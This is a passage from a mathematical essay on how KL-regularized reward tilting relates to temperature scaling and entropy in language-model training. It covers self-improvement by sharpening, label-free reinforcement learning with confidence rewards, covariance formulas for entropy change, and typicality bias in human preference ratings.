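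A second test used grade-school maths problems, with four small language models scoring the candidate answers. The fitted weight on the log-probability from the model that generated the candidates was 8.8 for Phi-3.5 Mini and −0.04 for Gemma 3 1B. Phi was right 81.5% of the time by itself and Gemma 43.7%, so it makes sense to trust Phi's probabilities more. However, the log-probabilities were averaged per token, so the weights aren't exponents on whole-response probabilities.

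### The cheapest way to lower entropy

Among all distributions with a given entropy below that of the reference model, the temperature-scaled one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. To prove this, let $p_\gamma$ be the temperature-scaled distribution with the required entropy, and $\pi$ any other distribution with the same entropy. Since $\log p_\gamma=\gamma\log p-\log Z_\gamma$,

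$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\gamma)=-H(\pi)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p]+\log Z_\gamma.$$

If we put $p_\gamma$ in place of $\pi$, the left side is zero. Subtracting that equation from the one above removes the entropies and $Z_\gamma$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\gamma)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_\gamma}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p]\big).$$

The divergence from the reference model itself is $-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p]$. The entropies are equal, so the bracket above is also the difference between the two divergences from $p$, and

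$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\gamma)=\gamma\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\gamma\,\|\,p)\big].$$

The left side is positive unless $\pi=p_\gamma$, so every other distribution with this entropy lies further from the reference model.

In the running example, the reference model has an entropy of 1.21 nats. Squaring its probabilities and renormalizing lowers the entropy to 0.82 nats and gives a divergence of 0.12 nats from the reference model. Swapping the new probabilities of A and B raises the divergence to 0.50 nats, and swapping those of A and D instead raises it to 1.07 nats. Neither swap changes the entropy.

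The proof needs a $\gamma$ that gives the required entropy. *Mismatched Exponents for Deterministic and Randomised Noise-Guessing Decoding* (2026), a paper on decoding noisy messages, has formulas that settle this. They imply that entropy falls continuously as $\gamma$ rises, unless all the possible responses are equally likely. If one response is the most likely, temperature scaling can reach any entropy between that of the reference model and zero. (Information theorists often call this family of distributions "tilted", as in *Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (2017), although the only thing tilting it is the distribution's own log-probability.)

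The noise-guessing paper instead pairs a distribution with a member of the family that has the same average of $\log p$, rather than the same entropy. The factor $\gamma$ then disappears from the identity, which becomes Csiszar's version of Pythagoras' theorem with the average of $\log p$ fixed. In each such pair, the temperature-scaled distribution has the higher entropy.

If we match the KL divergence from the reference model instead, similar algebra gives

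$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\gamma)=(\gamma-1)\big[H(\pi)-H(p_\gamma)\big].$$

For $\gamma>1$, this means that $\pi$ has at least as much entropy as $p_\gamma$. A model at a given KL distance from its reference on some prompt has therefore lost no more entropy than temperature scaling would lose at that distance.

A KL penalty alone keeps the model at the reference and does not push training towards a lower temperature. The reward determines the direction in which the model moves. Temperature scaling achieves the goal with the smallest KL divergence from the reference only when that goal is lower entropy.

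### A model's own log-probability as the reward

Researchers have used this special case to explain self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own output without outside feedback. Such training adds no information, so any gain needs an explanation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) proposes that good answers are already probable under the model but hard to find. The probability of a given response is easy to compute, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Always choosing the most likely next token doesn't generally find that response, but it does when a single response has more than half the probability.

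Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts probability towards responses that score highly under the model's own evaluation. Their theory mostly uses $\log p$ as the score. With a KL penalty, they get the exponent $1+1/\beta$, as in the formula above with $b=1$, and the distribution concentrates on the most likely response as $\beta$ goes to zero.

The policy may concentrate on the most probable response slowly as $\beta$ falls. If the best response is only 1% more probable than the runner-up, an exponent of 11 raises the odds between them from 1.01 to 1.12. Odds of 99 to 1 would take an exponent of about 460, or $\beta\approx0.002$. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for RLHF-style training therefore requires a minimum gap in probability between the top responses. They also analyse a method that draws many responses and trains on the most probable one. This method doesn't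 need the gap, because it picks the more probable of the two responses whenever both are drawn, but it needs more draws to find the best response when that response is rarer.

The most probable response is not necessarily good. Huang and colleagues tested choosing the most probable of 50 samples, using seven models on six tasks. This often beat picking the most likely token at each step. For one model on maths problems, correct answers were noticeably more probable than wrong ones.

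Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a formula for when sharpening helps. Let $g(y)$ be the true quality of a response. Differentiating its average under $p_\gamma$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\gamma}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p_\gamma}(g,\log p).$$

Raising the exponent $\gamma$ increases average quality as long as better responses tend to be more probable, meaning that quality and $\log p$ have a positive covariance under the distribution at the current exponent. If quality is a constant plus a positive multiple of $\log p$, sharpening never reduces average quality. In the running example, with the original reward as the measure of quality, the covariance is negative. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 cuts the average reward from 0.173 to 0.063 because probability shifts from D to A.

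Tomihari and Sato tested this on 500 competition maths problems, using the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary samples were correct 50.8% of the time. An approximate sampler for the whole-response distribution with $\gamma=4$ reached 71.4%, and token-level temperature with the same exponent reached 68.3%. After they trained the model on its own sharpened answers to 500 other problems, ordinary sampling scored 64.3%. As a control, they sharpened a model with random weights. Its answers became more probable, but it still got every problem wrong.

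### When the reward changes with the model

So far the reward has come from a frozen copy of the model. Some methods instead compute it from the model in training, so the reward changes as the model does. Suppose the reward is $\log\pi(y)$. Its average is minus the entropy of $\pi$, and the objective becomes

$$-H(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=(\beta-1)H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p].$$

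For $\beta>1$, dividing the objective by $\beta-1$ gives the familiar problem, and the optimum is proportional to $p(y)^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Slocum and colleagues' formula gives the same exponent if we set the reward to zero and the entropy weight to $\beta-1$.

At $\beta=1$ the entropy term vanishes, and any distribution over the most likely responses is optimal. When $\beta<1$, the objective increases with lower entropy as well as higher base probability. Putting all the probability on a single most likely response minimises entropy and maximises base probability, so the optimum is complete collapse to the mode. The table gives the two exponents and the resulting probability of A in the running example.

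| $\beta$ | Exponent, frozen reward | Probability of A | Exponent, current-model reward | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.526 | 1.11 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.624 | 2.00 | 0.727 |
| 1.1 | 1.91 | 0.710 | 11.0 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.727 | none | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.9995 | none | 1 |

If the reward is $b$ times the log-probability, the exponent is $\beta/(\beta-b)$ and collapse begins at $\beta=b$. Training code usually treats the reward as a fixed number when it computes an update, but this doesn't affect the result. The term it leaves out averages to $b$ times the derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

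A frozen reward avoids this feedback. *Conf-Profile* (2025), a method for inferring facts about users without labelled data, weights its reward by a frozen model's confidence scores to reduce the risk that the model being trained learns to produce artificially high confidence.

### Reinforcement learning without labels

In 2025 several groups began training models on maths problems with nothing but the model's confidence as the reward. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy and reported gains on five reasoning benchmarks with models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used "self-certainty", which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages this over the response. They compared it with a reward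 for correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 7,500 maths problems, the scores in percent were:

| Training reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The confidence reward did nearly as well on maths and better on code. It also made this model's responses much longer, which would be unexpected from a lower whole-response temperature because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Self-certainty is not a linear function of $\log p$, because it is an average over the response and depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next.

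The training algorithm takes these experiments further from the special case. Zhao and colleagues sample seven responses per problem and divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation within that group. If the reward had been a frozen $\log p$, this step would have multiplied it by a different $b$ for each problem. A standard deviation of 5 nats gives $b=0.2$, and one of 20 nats gives $b=0.05$. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponents would be 3 and 1.5, and no single temperature can match both.

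He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. One, majority vote, rewards responses whose final answer is the most common among several samples. Early in training, it worked as well as or better than a reward for correct answers, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the KL penalty, training temperature, batch size and number of samples, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. With the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

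The formula for a current-model reward predicts eventual collapse when $\beta$ is small, and Zhao and colleagues' default was 0.005. How the models collapsed depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the response, answers became too short. When it was an average of log-probability or entropy over tokens, the model filled its answers with repetition, because repeated text has a high average probability. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting as the reward declined more slowly.

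He et al. describe all these methods as sharpening the initial distribution. For majority voting, at least, "sharpening" has a looser meaning than temperature scaling. They prove that if the most common answer stays the same throughout training, the model converges to the reference model conditional on that answer. All the ways of writing that answer keep their relative probabilities, whereas temperature scaling favours the single most probable text.

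Lowering the temperature and majority voting can even lead to different answers. Suppose one text that answers 5 has a probability of 0.4, and six texts that answer 7 have a probability of 0.1 each. Lowering the temperature leads to 5, while majority voting leads to 7, with the probability spread evenly over the six texts. Under majority voting, the entropy rises slightly, from 1.75 to 1.79 nats.

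Both processes depend on which outputs the model already makes likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says entropy-based rewards are informative only if good solutions already have a useful share of the probability and confidence correlates with correctness. To test this, He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding average log-probability, and checked the answer it gave when it always chose the most likely token. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the answer was correct but made the model more confident in it.

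The formulas in this section treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model then correctly answered two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

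## How reweighting by a reward changes entropy

Reweighting by a reward that is a linear function of the base model's log-probability only changes the temperature. Few real rewards are exactly linear in this way, but a regression can split any reward into a linear part and a residual.

### Fitting a line to the reward

Take one prompt and write $\ell(y)=\log p(y)$ for the base log-probability of a response. Draw many responses from the reference model, plot the reward of each one against its $\ell$, and fit a least-squares line:

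$$r(y)=a+b\,\ell(y)+e(y),\qquad b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)}.$$

The remainder $e$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with $\ell$ under the reference model. With the reward split this way, the optimum has the tempered-and-tilted form that Wang and colleagues study:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto p(y)^{1+b/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(e(y)/\beta\big).$$

Every reward therefore acts as a temperature change followed by a tilt towards whatever the line fails to explain.

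The slope $b$ is the average increase in reward per extra nat of log-probability, and together with $\beta$ it sets the size of the temperature change. The correlation $\rho$ between $r$ and $\ell$ measures how closely the reward follows the line, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the reward's variance that the line explains. The slope and correlation are related by $b=\rho\,\mathrm{sd}(r)/\mathrm{sd}(\ell)$, where sd is the standard deviation, so doubling the reward doubles $b$ but doesn't change $\rho$. A reward of $0.01\,\ell$ has a slope of only 0.01 but a correlation of 1, so tilting by it only changes the temperature, and only slightly unless $\beta$ is small.

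In the running example, only D earns a reward, which is $\ln 4$. The fitted slope is −0.45 and the correlation is −0.57, so the line explains about a third of the variance. Both are negative because D is one of the two least probable responses. At $\beta=1$ the exponent is 0.55, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.83. The next table shows the effect of applying the two parts of the reward separately and then together.

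| Reward applied at $\beta=1$ | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.213 |
| Log-probability part | 0.381 | 0.261 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 1.334 |
| Remainder | 0.492 | 0.180 | 0.066 | 0.262 | 1.187 |
| Both | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.364 | 1.264 |

The log-probability part alone raises the entropy by 0.121 nats, and the remainder alone lowers it by 0.026. Together they raise it by 0.051, which is less than the 0.095 obtained by adding the separate changes. The effects don't add because the remainder is uncorrelated with $\ell$ only under the reference model, and tilting moves the distribution away from that model.

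### The rate at which entropy changes

To see where these numbers come from, let $\lambda=1/\beta$ and follow the tilted distribution $\pi_\lambda\propto p\,e^{\lambda r}$ as $\lambda$ grows from zero. A response gains probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the current average. The average of any score $f$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f,r),$$

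a standard identity that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) lists among the basic facts about tilting. The subscript means that the average and the covariance are under $\pi_\lambda$. Since $\log\pi_\lambda=\ell+\lambda r-\log Z$, the entropy is

$$H(\pi_\lambda)=-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]+\log Z.$$

Now differentiate each term. The first gives $-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\ell)$. The second gives $-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]-\lambda\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average reward, which cancels the first half of that, so

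$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda}=-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\ell)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r).$$

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves the same formula for a model of reinforcement learning in which the tilt reweights solution strategies instead of texts.

The variance term can only lower entropy, while the covariance term lowers it if more probable responses tend to get higher rewards and raises it if they tend to get lower ones. At $\lambda=0$ the variance term vanishes and the rate is $-\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\ell)=-b\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)$. The remainder doesn't appear in this rate, so at the start only the log-probability part of the reward changes entropy. In the running example the starting rate is +0.150. Linear extrapolation from this rate gives a rise of 0.0150 nats at $\lambda=0.1$, where the true rise is 0.0147, and 0.150 nats at $\lambda=1$, where the true rise is 0.051.

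The remainder comes in at second order. If a reward is all remainder, the second derivative of entropy at $\lambda=0$ is

$$-\mathrm{Var}_p(e)-\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^2(\ell-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell])\big].$$

If the remainder varies as much among probable responses as among improbable ones, the last term is zero and the remainder lowers entropy by about $\lambda^2\mathrm{Var}_p(e)/2$. If it varies more among improbable responses, entropy falls less or even rises. This happens to some extent in the running example, because C and D are the least probable responses and have the largest remainders.

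A second-order effect sounds negligible, but it grows with $1/\beta^2$ while the first-order effect grows with $1/\beta$. Suppose rewards and log-probabilities follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) under the reference model. Tilting then moves the averages and leaves the spreads unchanged, and the entropy lost is exactly

$$\lambda b\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)+\tfrac12\lambda^2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(e).$$

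Let the standard deviation of $\ell$ be 10 nats, that of the remainder 1, and the slope 0.02, which makes $\rho$ about 0.2.

| $\beta$ | Loss from log-probability part (nats) | Loss from remainder (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 50 |

At $\beta=1$, the temperature change accounts for most of the entropy loss. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the remainder accounts for more than two thirds of the loss, even though it had no effect at the start. The last row is unrealistic because it would need a reference model whose reward distribution stays bell-shaped out to ten standard deviations, but it shows that tilting by a reward can be very different from changing the temperature and still greatly reduce entropy.

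### A rule for small KL budgets

Comparing two rewards at the same $\beta$ mixes up their direction with their scale. It is fairer to give both the same KL divergence from the reference model. Call this budget $D$. For a tilted distribution, the divergence is

$$D=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,p)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]-\log Z.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, $\log Z$ is close to $\lambda\mathbb{E}_p[r]+\tfrac12\lambda^2\mathrm{Var}_p(r)$, an expansion that *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses to compare tilts by two different rewards. The average reward is close to $\mathbb{E}_p[r]+\lambda\mathrm{Var}_p(r)$. Substituting both gives

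$$D\approx\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\approx\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\mathrm{sd}_p(r)}.$$

*BRAT* (2026) gives the same leading term for the divergence in the opposite order, so the order stops mattering for small tilts. The last step is to multiply this $\lambda$ by the starting rate, $-\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\ell)=-\rho\,\mathrm{sd}_p(r)\,\mathrm{sd}_p(\ell)$:

$$\Delta H\approx-\rho\,\sqrt{2D\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)}.$$

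For a small KL budget, the change in entropy depends on the budget, the correlation $\rho$ between the reward and the base log-probability, and the standard deviation of the log-probabilities. Once these are fixed, the reward's scale and $\beta$ don't matter. If the standard deviation is 10 nats, a budget of 0.5 nats changes the entropy by about $-10\rho$ nats, so entropy falls by about 2 nats when $\rho=0.2$ and rises by about 2 nats when $\rho=-0.2$.

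A correlation cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of $\ell$. So for a given small KL divergence, lowering the temperature reduces entropy the most, and likewise raising the temperature increases it the most. The rule uses $\rho$ rather than the slope $b$ because it fixes the KL divergence. The slope is the right number for predicting the effect of a given $\beta$.

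If we don't ignore the second-order term, the joint bell curve gives

$$\Delta H=-\rho\,\sqrt{2D\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)}-D$$

for a budget of any size. The extra $-D$ applies whatever the sign of $\rho$, so it makes losses larger and gains smaller. It grows faster than the square root, and past $D=2\rho^2\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)$ it is the larger of the two. With a negative $\rho$, entropy falls below its starting value from that point on.

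### The exact account

There is also a formula that needs no approximation and covers every policy, including ones that training has left far from the optimum. By definition $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell]$, and the reference model's entropy is $H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]$. Combining the two gives

$$H(p)-H(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)+\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]\big).$$

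The entropy lost equals the KL divergence from the reference model plus the rise in average log-probability under that model. Because the divergence is never negative, entropy can increase only if this average falls by more than the divergence, which requires the policy to move toward responses that are less probable under the reference model.

In the running example, squaring the probabilities ($\gamma=2$) lowers entropy by 0.390 nats, of which 0.123 is divergence and 0.268 is higher log-probability (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The small-budget rule predicts a loss of 0.285 nats at this divergence, and adding the divergence $D$ raises the prediction to 0.407.

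The reward of $\ln 4$ for D works in the other direction. The table follows it as $\beta$ falls.

| $\beta$ | Entropy | Change in entropy | KL divergence | Change in average base log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.273 | +0.060 | 0.036 | −0.096 |
| 1.4 | 1.281 | +0.068 | 0.083 | −0.151 |
| 1 | 1.264 | +0.051 | 0.186 | −0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | −0.308 | 0.873 | −0.565 |
| 0.25 | 0.148 | −1.065 | 1.905 | −0.840 |

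As $\beta$ decreases, entropy rises to a peak at $\beta=1.4$, then falls, dropping below the reference model's entropy at about $\beta=0.79$. It falls after the peak because the divergence from the reference model then grows faster than the average log-probability under that model declines.

Suppose the reward of $\ln 4$ went to A instead of D. At $\beta=1$ the optimum would be (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.708 nats and a divergence of 0.193 from the reference model. The optimum that favours D has nearly the same divergence, but its entropy is 0.05 nats higher than the reference model's, while the entropy of the optimum that favours A is half a nat lower. Tilting can therefore increase or reduce diversity, depending on which responses the reward favours.

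The exact account also explains why temperature scaling loses the most entropy for a given divergence. Once the divergence is fixed, the entropy lost depends only on how much the average log-probability rises. Tilting by a score raises its average as much as possible for a given divergence, and tilting by log-probability is temperature scaling. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) applies the same property of tilting to diffusion models, choosing for each prompt the weakest tilt that reaches a target reward.

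In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no policy can move the average reward by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2D}$ if the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. The proof works for any score, including log-probability, so under the same condition the average log-probability can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2D}$ and entropy can fall by at most $D+\sqrt{2\sigma^2D}$. This bound has the same form as the bell-curve formula at $\rho=1$ and holds at every budget, but it may be loose because $\sigma^2$ is at least as large as the ordinary variance and can be much larger when the distribution is lopsided.

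One can estimate the account before any training takes place. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the optimum changes the average of any score by a covariance under the reference model. For base log-probability it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]=\mathrm{Cov}_p\!\left(\ell,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

They estimate the KL divergence from the same samples, so responses from the reference model and their rewards are enough to predict the entropy of the optimum. They themselves use the method to predict gains in reward, and report fast convergence on a safety task and a summarization task. At small $\beta$, rare responses can make this estimate inaccurate, as they do with estimates of $Z$.

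*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) describes an inherent "anti-correlation" between probability and quality in models trained by RLHF, but this isn't evidence about $\rho$. The paper proves that in a large sample from the optimum, the average of $\ell$ plus the average of $r/\beta$ is close to a constant. This follows from $\log\pi^*=\ell+r/\beta-\log Z$, since the average of $\log\pi^*$ over a large sample is close to minus the entropy. The theorem holds for every reward, including $r=\ell$, for which probability and reward are perfectly correlated, so it doesn't show whether a reward favours probable or improbable responses under the reference model, which determines whether entropy starts by falling or rising.

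### The same covariance during training

The derivative can also be written with the current model's log-probability in place of the reference model's. Because $\log\pi_\lambda$ equals $\ell+\lambda r$ up to a constant, the two terms combine into

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda}=-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\log\pi_\lambda).$$

Researchers can check it in this form step by step during training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives it as a first-order approximation for one update of the natural policy gradient, an idealized training algorithm. Liu shows that this algorithm follows the tilting path exactly in his model, with $\lambda$ growing during training.

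Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on automatically checked maths and coding problems, without a KL penalty. Per-token entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, they tracked the covariance using a variant of the formula for the ordinary policy gradient. It stayed positive throughout, which fits the continued fall in entropy, and it was larger on problems that the model already solved often. The correct answers to such problems tend to be the probable ones, so rewarding them resembles lowering the temperature. They claim in the abstract that covariance and entropy change "matched exactly", but the experiment shows two curves with similar shapes. They also divided each log-probability by the length of the response, so their covariance is not quite the one in the derivative.

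Their intervention gives better evidence that the covariance matters. The top 0.02% of tokens had a covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 overall. When Cui and colleagues penalized changes to the highest-covariance tokens, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary training at the point where ordinary training's entropy levelled off. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6.

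Attempts to predict entropy changes from the covariance have had mixed results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations between the covariance terms and the actual change in entropy from step to step. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas real training uses a different optimizer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a much better fit. Across 44 transitions between neighbouring checkpoints in 11 runs, the approximation got the sign of the entropy change right 42 times, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. Part of the disagreement may come from the time scale, since noise in single updates can average out between checkpoints. The covariance looks more reliable for predicting the direction of entropy over a stretch of training than for a single step.

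Entropy can also rise for part of the output. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) works out the effect for individual tokens in correct answers. Rewarding an already likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it, as the reward for D does in the running example.

A reward based on average log-probability per token can affect entropy differently from one based on total log-probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) argues that a reward equal to the model's own average log-probability per token must lower entropy with every update, because it correlates positively with the log-probability of the response. This argument holds if all responses have about the same length. If long responses have a higher average but a lower total than short ones, the covariance between the reward and the total log-probability can be negative, and the update then raises the entropy of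 whole responses.

Cui and colleagues also found that accuracy $R$ followed entropy closely in their runs, along the curve $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$ with two fitted constants. Liu derives a more general version by tilting a uniform starting distribution. Because all strategies start out equally probable, the log-probability term of the exact account is zero, and each nat of divergence lowers entropy by one nat. The gap between the average reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $e^{H/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ describes how crowded the strategies are near the best possible reward. Cui and colleagues' curve is the case $\kappa=1$. A language model's starting distribution is far from uniform, so this derivation may explain the curve but doesn't prove that it must appear.

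### Far from the reference model

Liu's lemma states that entropy rises before it collapses exactly when the reward has a negative covariance with log-probability at the start. The proof covers only the first instant of the tilt, and entropy can change direction later. For example, three responses with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 and rewards 1, 0 and 2 have a starting covariance of 0.19. Because this is positive, entropy falls at first, but it then rises before it collapses.

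| $\beta$ | First response | Second | Third | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 0.147 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first response gains probability from the second, and entropy drops to about a third of its starting value. Then the third response, which is rare but has the highest reward, catches up with the first, and entropy rises to twice its starting value before it collapses. The third response would barely affect a regression on samples from the reference model, because it appears only once in a thousand draws. Neither $b$ nor $\rho$ indicates that a reversal like this will happen, although the full derivative and the exact account remain correct along the whole path.

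### Ideas and wording

All these results are about the probabilities of texts, and the entropy of texts can rise while the variety of ideas falls. Suppose that A and D in the running example make the same point in different words, while B and C each make a different point. The three ideas start with probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 and an entropy of 0.90 nats. Tilting towards D at $\beta=1$ changes the probabilities to 0.727, 0.182 and 0.091 and lowers the entropy of the ideas to 0.76 nats, but it raises the entropy of the texts from 1.213 to 1.264 nats. Both changes happen because the reward favours D, which is a rare wording of the most common idea.

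Liu gives a numerical example of the same pattern. As the tilt concentrates probability on fewer solution strategies, the entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14 nats, while the entropy over tokens rises from 6.85 to 7.27, because the remaining strategy can be worded in many ways. A reward that favours length can have a similar effect. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so such a reward tends to have a negative $\rho$ and to raise the entropy of whole responses, even if their content is no more varied.

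The formulas do carry over to ideas if we change what they are about. The optimum multiplies the probability of each idea $M$ by the average tilting factor of the texts that express it:

$$\pi^*(M)=\frac{p(M)\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid M\big]}{Z}.$$

The distribution over ideas is again tilted, with $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}\mid M]$ as the reward for an idea and $\log p(M)$ as its log-probability. The variety of ideas starts to fall if this reward favours common ideas, and to rise if it favours rare ones. This is harder to measure, because the probability of an idea is a sum over all the ways to express it, and a language model gives the probability of only one text at a time.

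## How closely learned rewards follow base log-probability

Running the previous section's regression on responses from the reference model would give the slope $b$ and the correlation $\rho$ for a real reward model. Most of the published evidence comes from other measurements. Some studies use log-probability per token instead of the total, some use text that the reference model didn't write, and some measure the preferences of people or AI judges instead of the scores of a trained reward model.

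### Typicality bias in human ratings

The idea that raters favour probable text is the subject of Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and call this typicality bias. The argument starts from psychology, where experiments have found that people come to like things they see often and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. They write the reward as

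$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\log p(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $u$ is the true usefulness of the response and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* reports the result for 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, supplied the log-probabilities, and a Bradley–Terry regression predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one response was more probable than the other by one standard deviation of the gaps, its odds of the higher rating were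 1.42 to 1.47 to 1. (These figures are from the version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, before *Verbalized Sampling* appeared at ICML 2026.)

A second regression used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness. It gave smaller values of $\alpha$, 0.46 and 0.49, but larger odds, 1.80 and 1.83. The odds can rise while $\alpha$ falls because the gaps in log-probability vary more in the full set. For Llama, the reported odds imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 nats per token for the matched pairs and 1.29 for all pairs.

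The paper also checks how often a base model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. With five smaller models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, the share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The paper describes every result as above chance, but the margin of error for 2,500 pairs is about 2 percentage points, so 51.6% could be chance. In one dataset, GPT-4 chose the preferred responses instead of people. The check also doesn't match the two responses in each pair on quality, so a base model that gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones will agree with raters more than half the time, even if the raters don't care about familiarity.

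The HelpSteer test is better in this respect, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. If a pretrained model assigns higher probability to clear writing, $\alpha$ reflects some real quality as well as bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, show how hard it is to separate predictability from quality. They tried to produce pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made stories less predictable by 0.77 nats per token on average, but one of the four they read blind contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence. Across both sets, they judged the more predictable story better in six of eight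 pairs. Eight pairs are too few to estimate anything, and half were chosen for their wide gaps in predictability, but they show that a preference for predictable text can be a preference for text that makes sense.

### From a preference to an exponent

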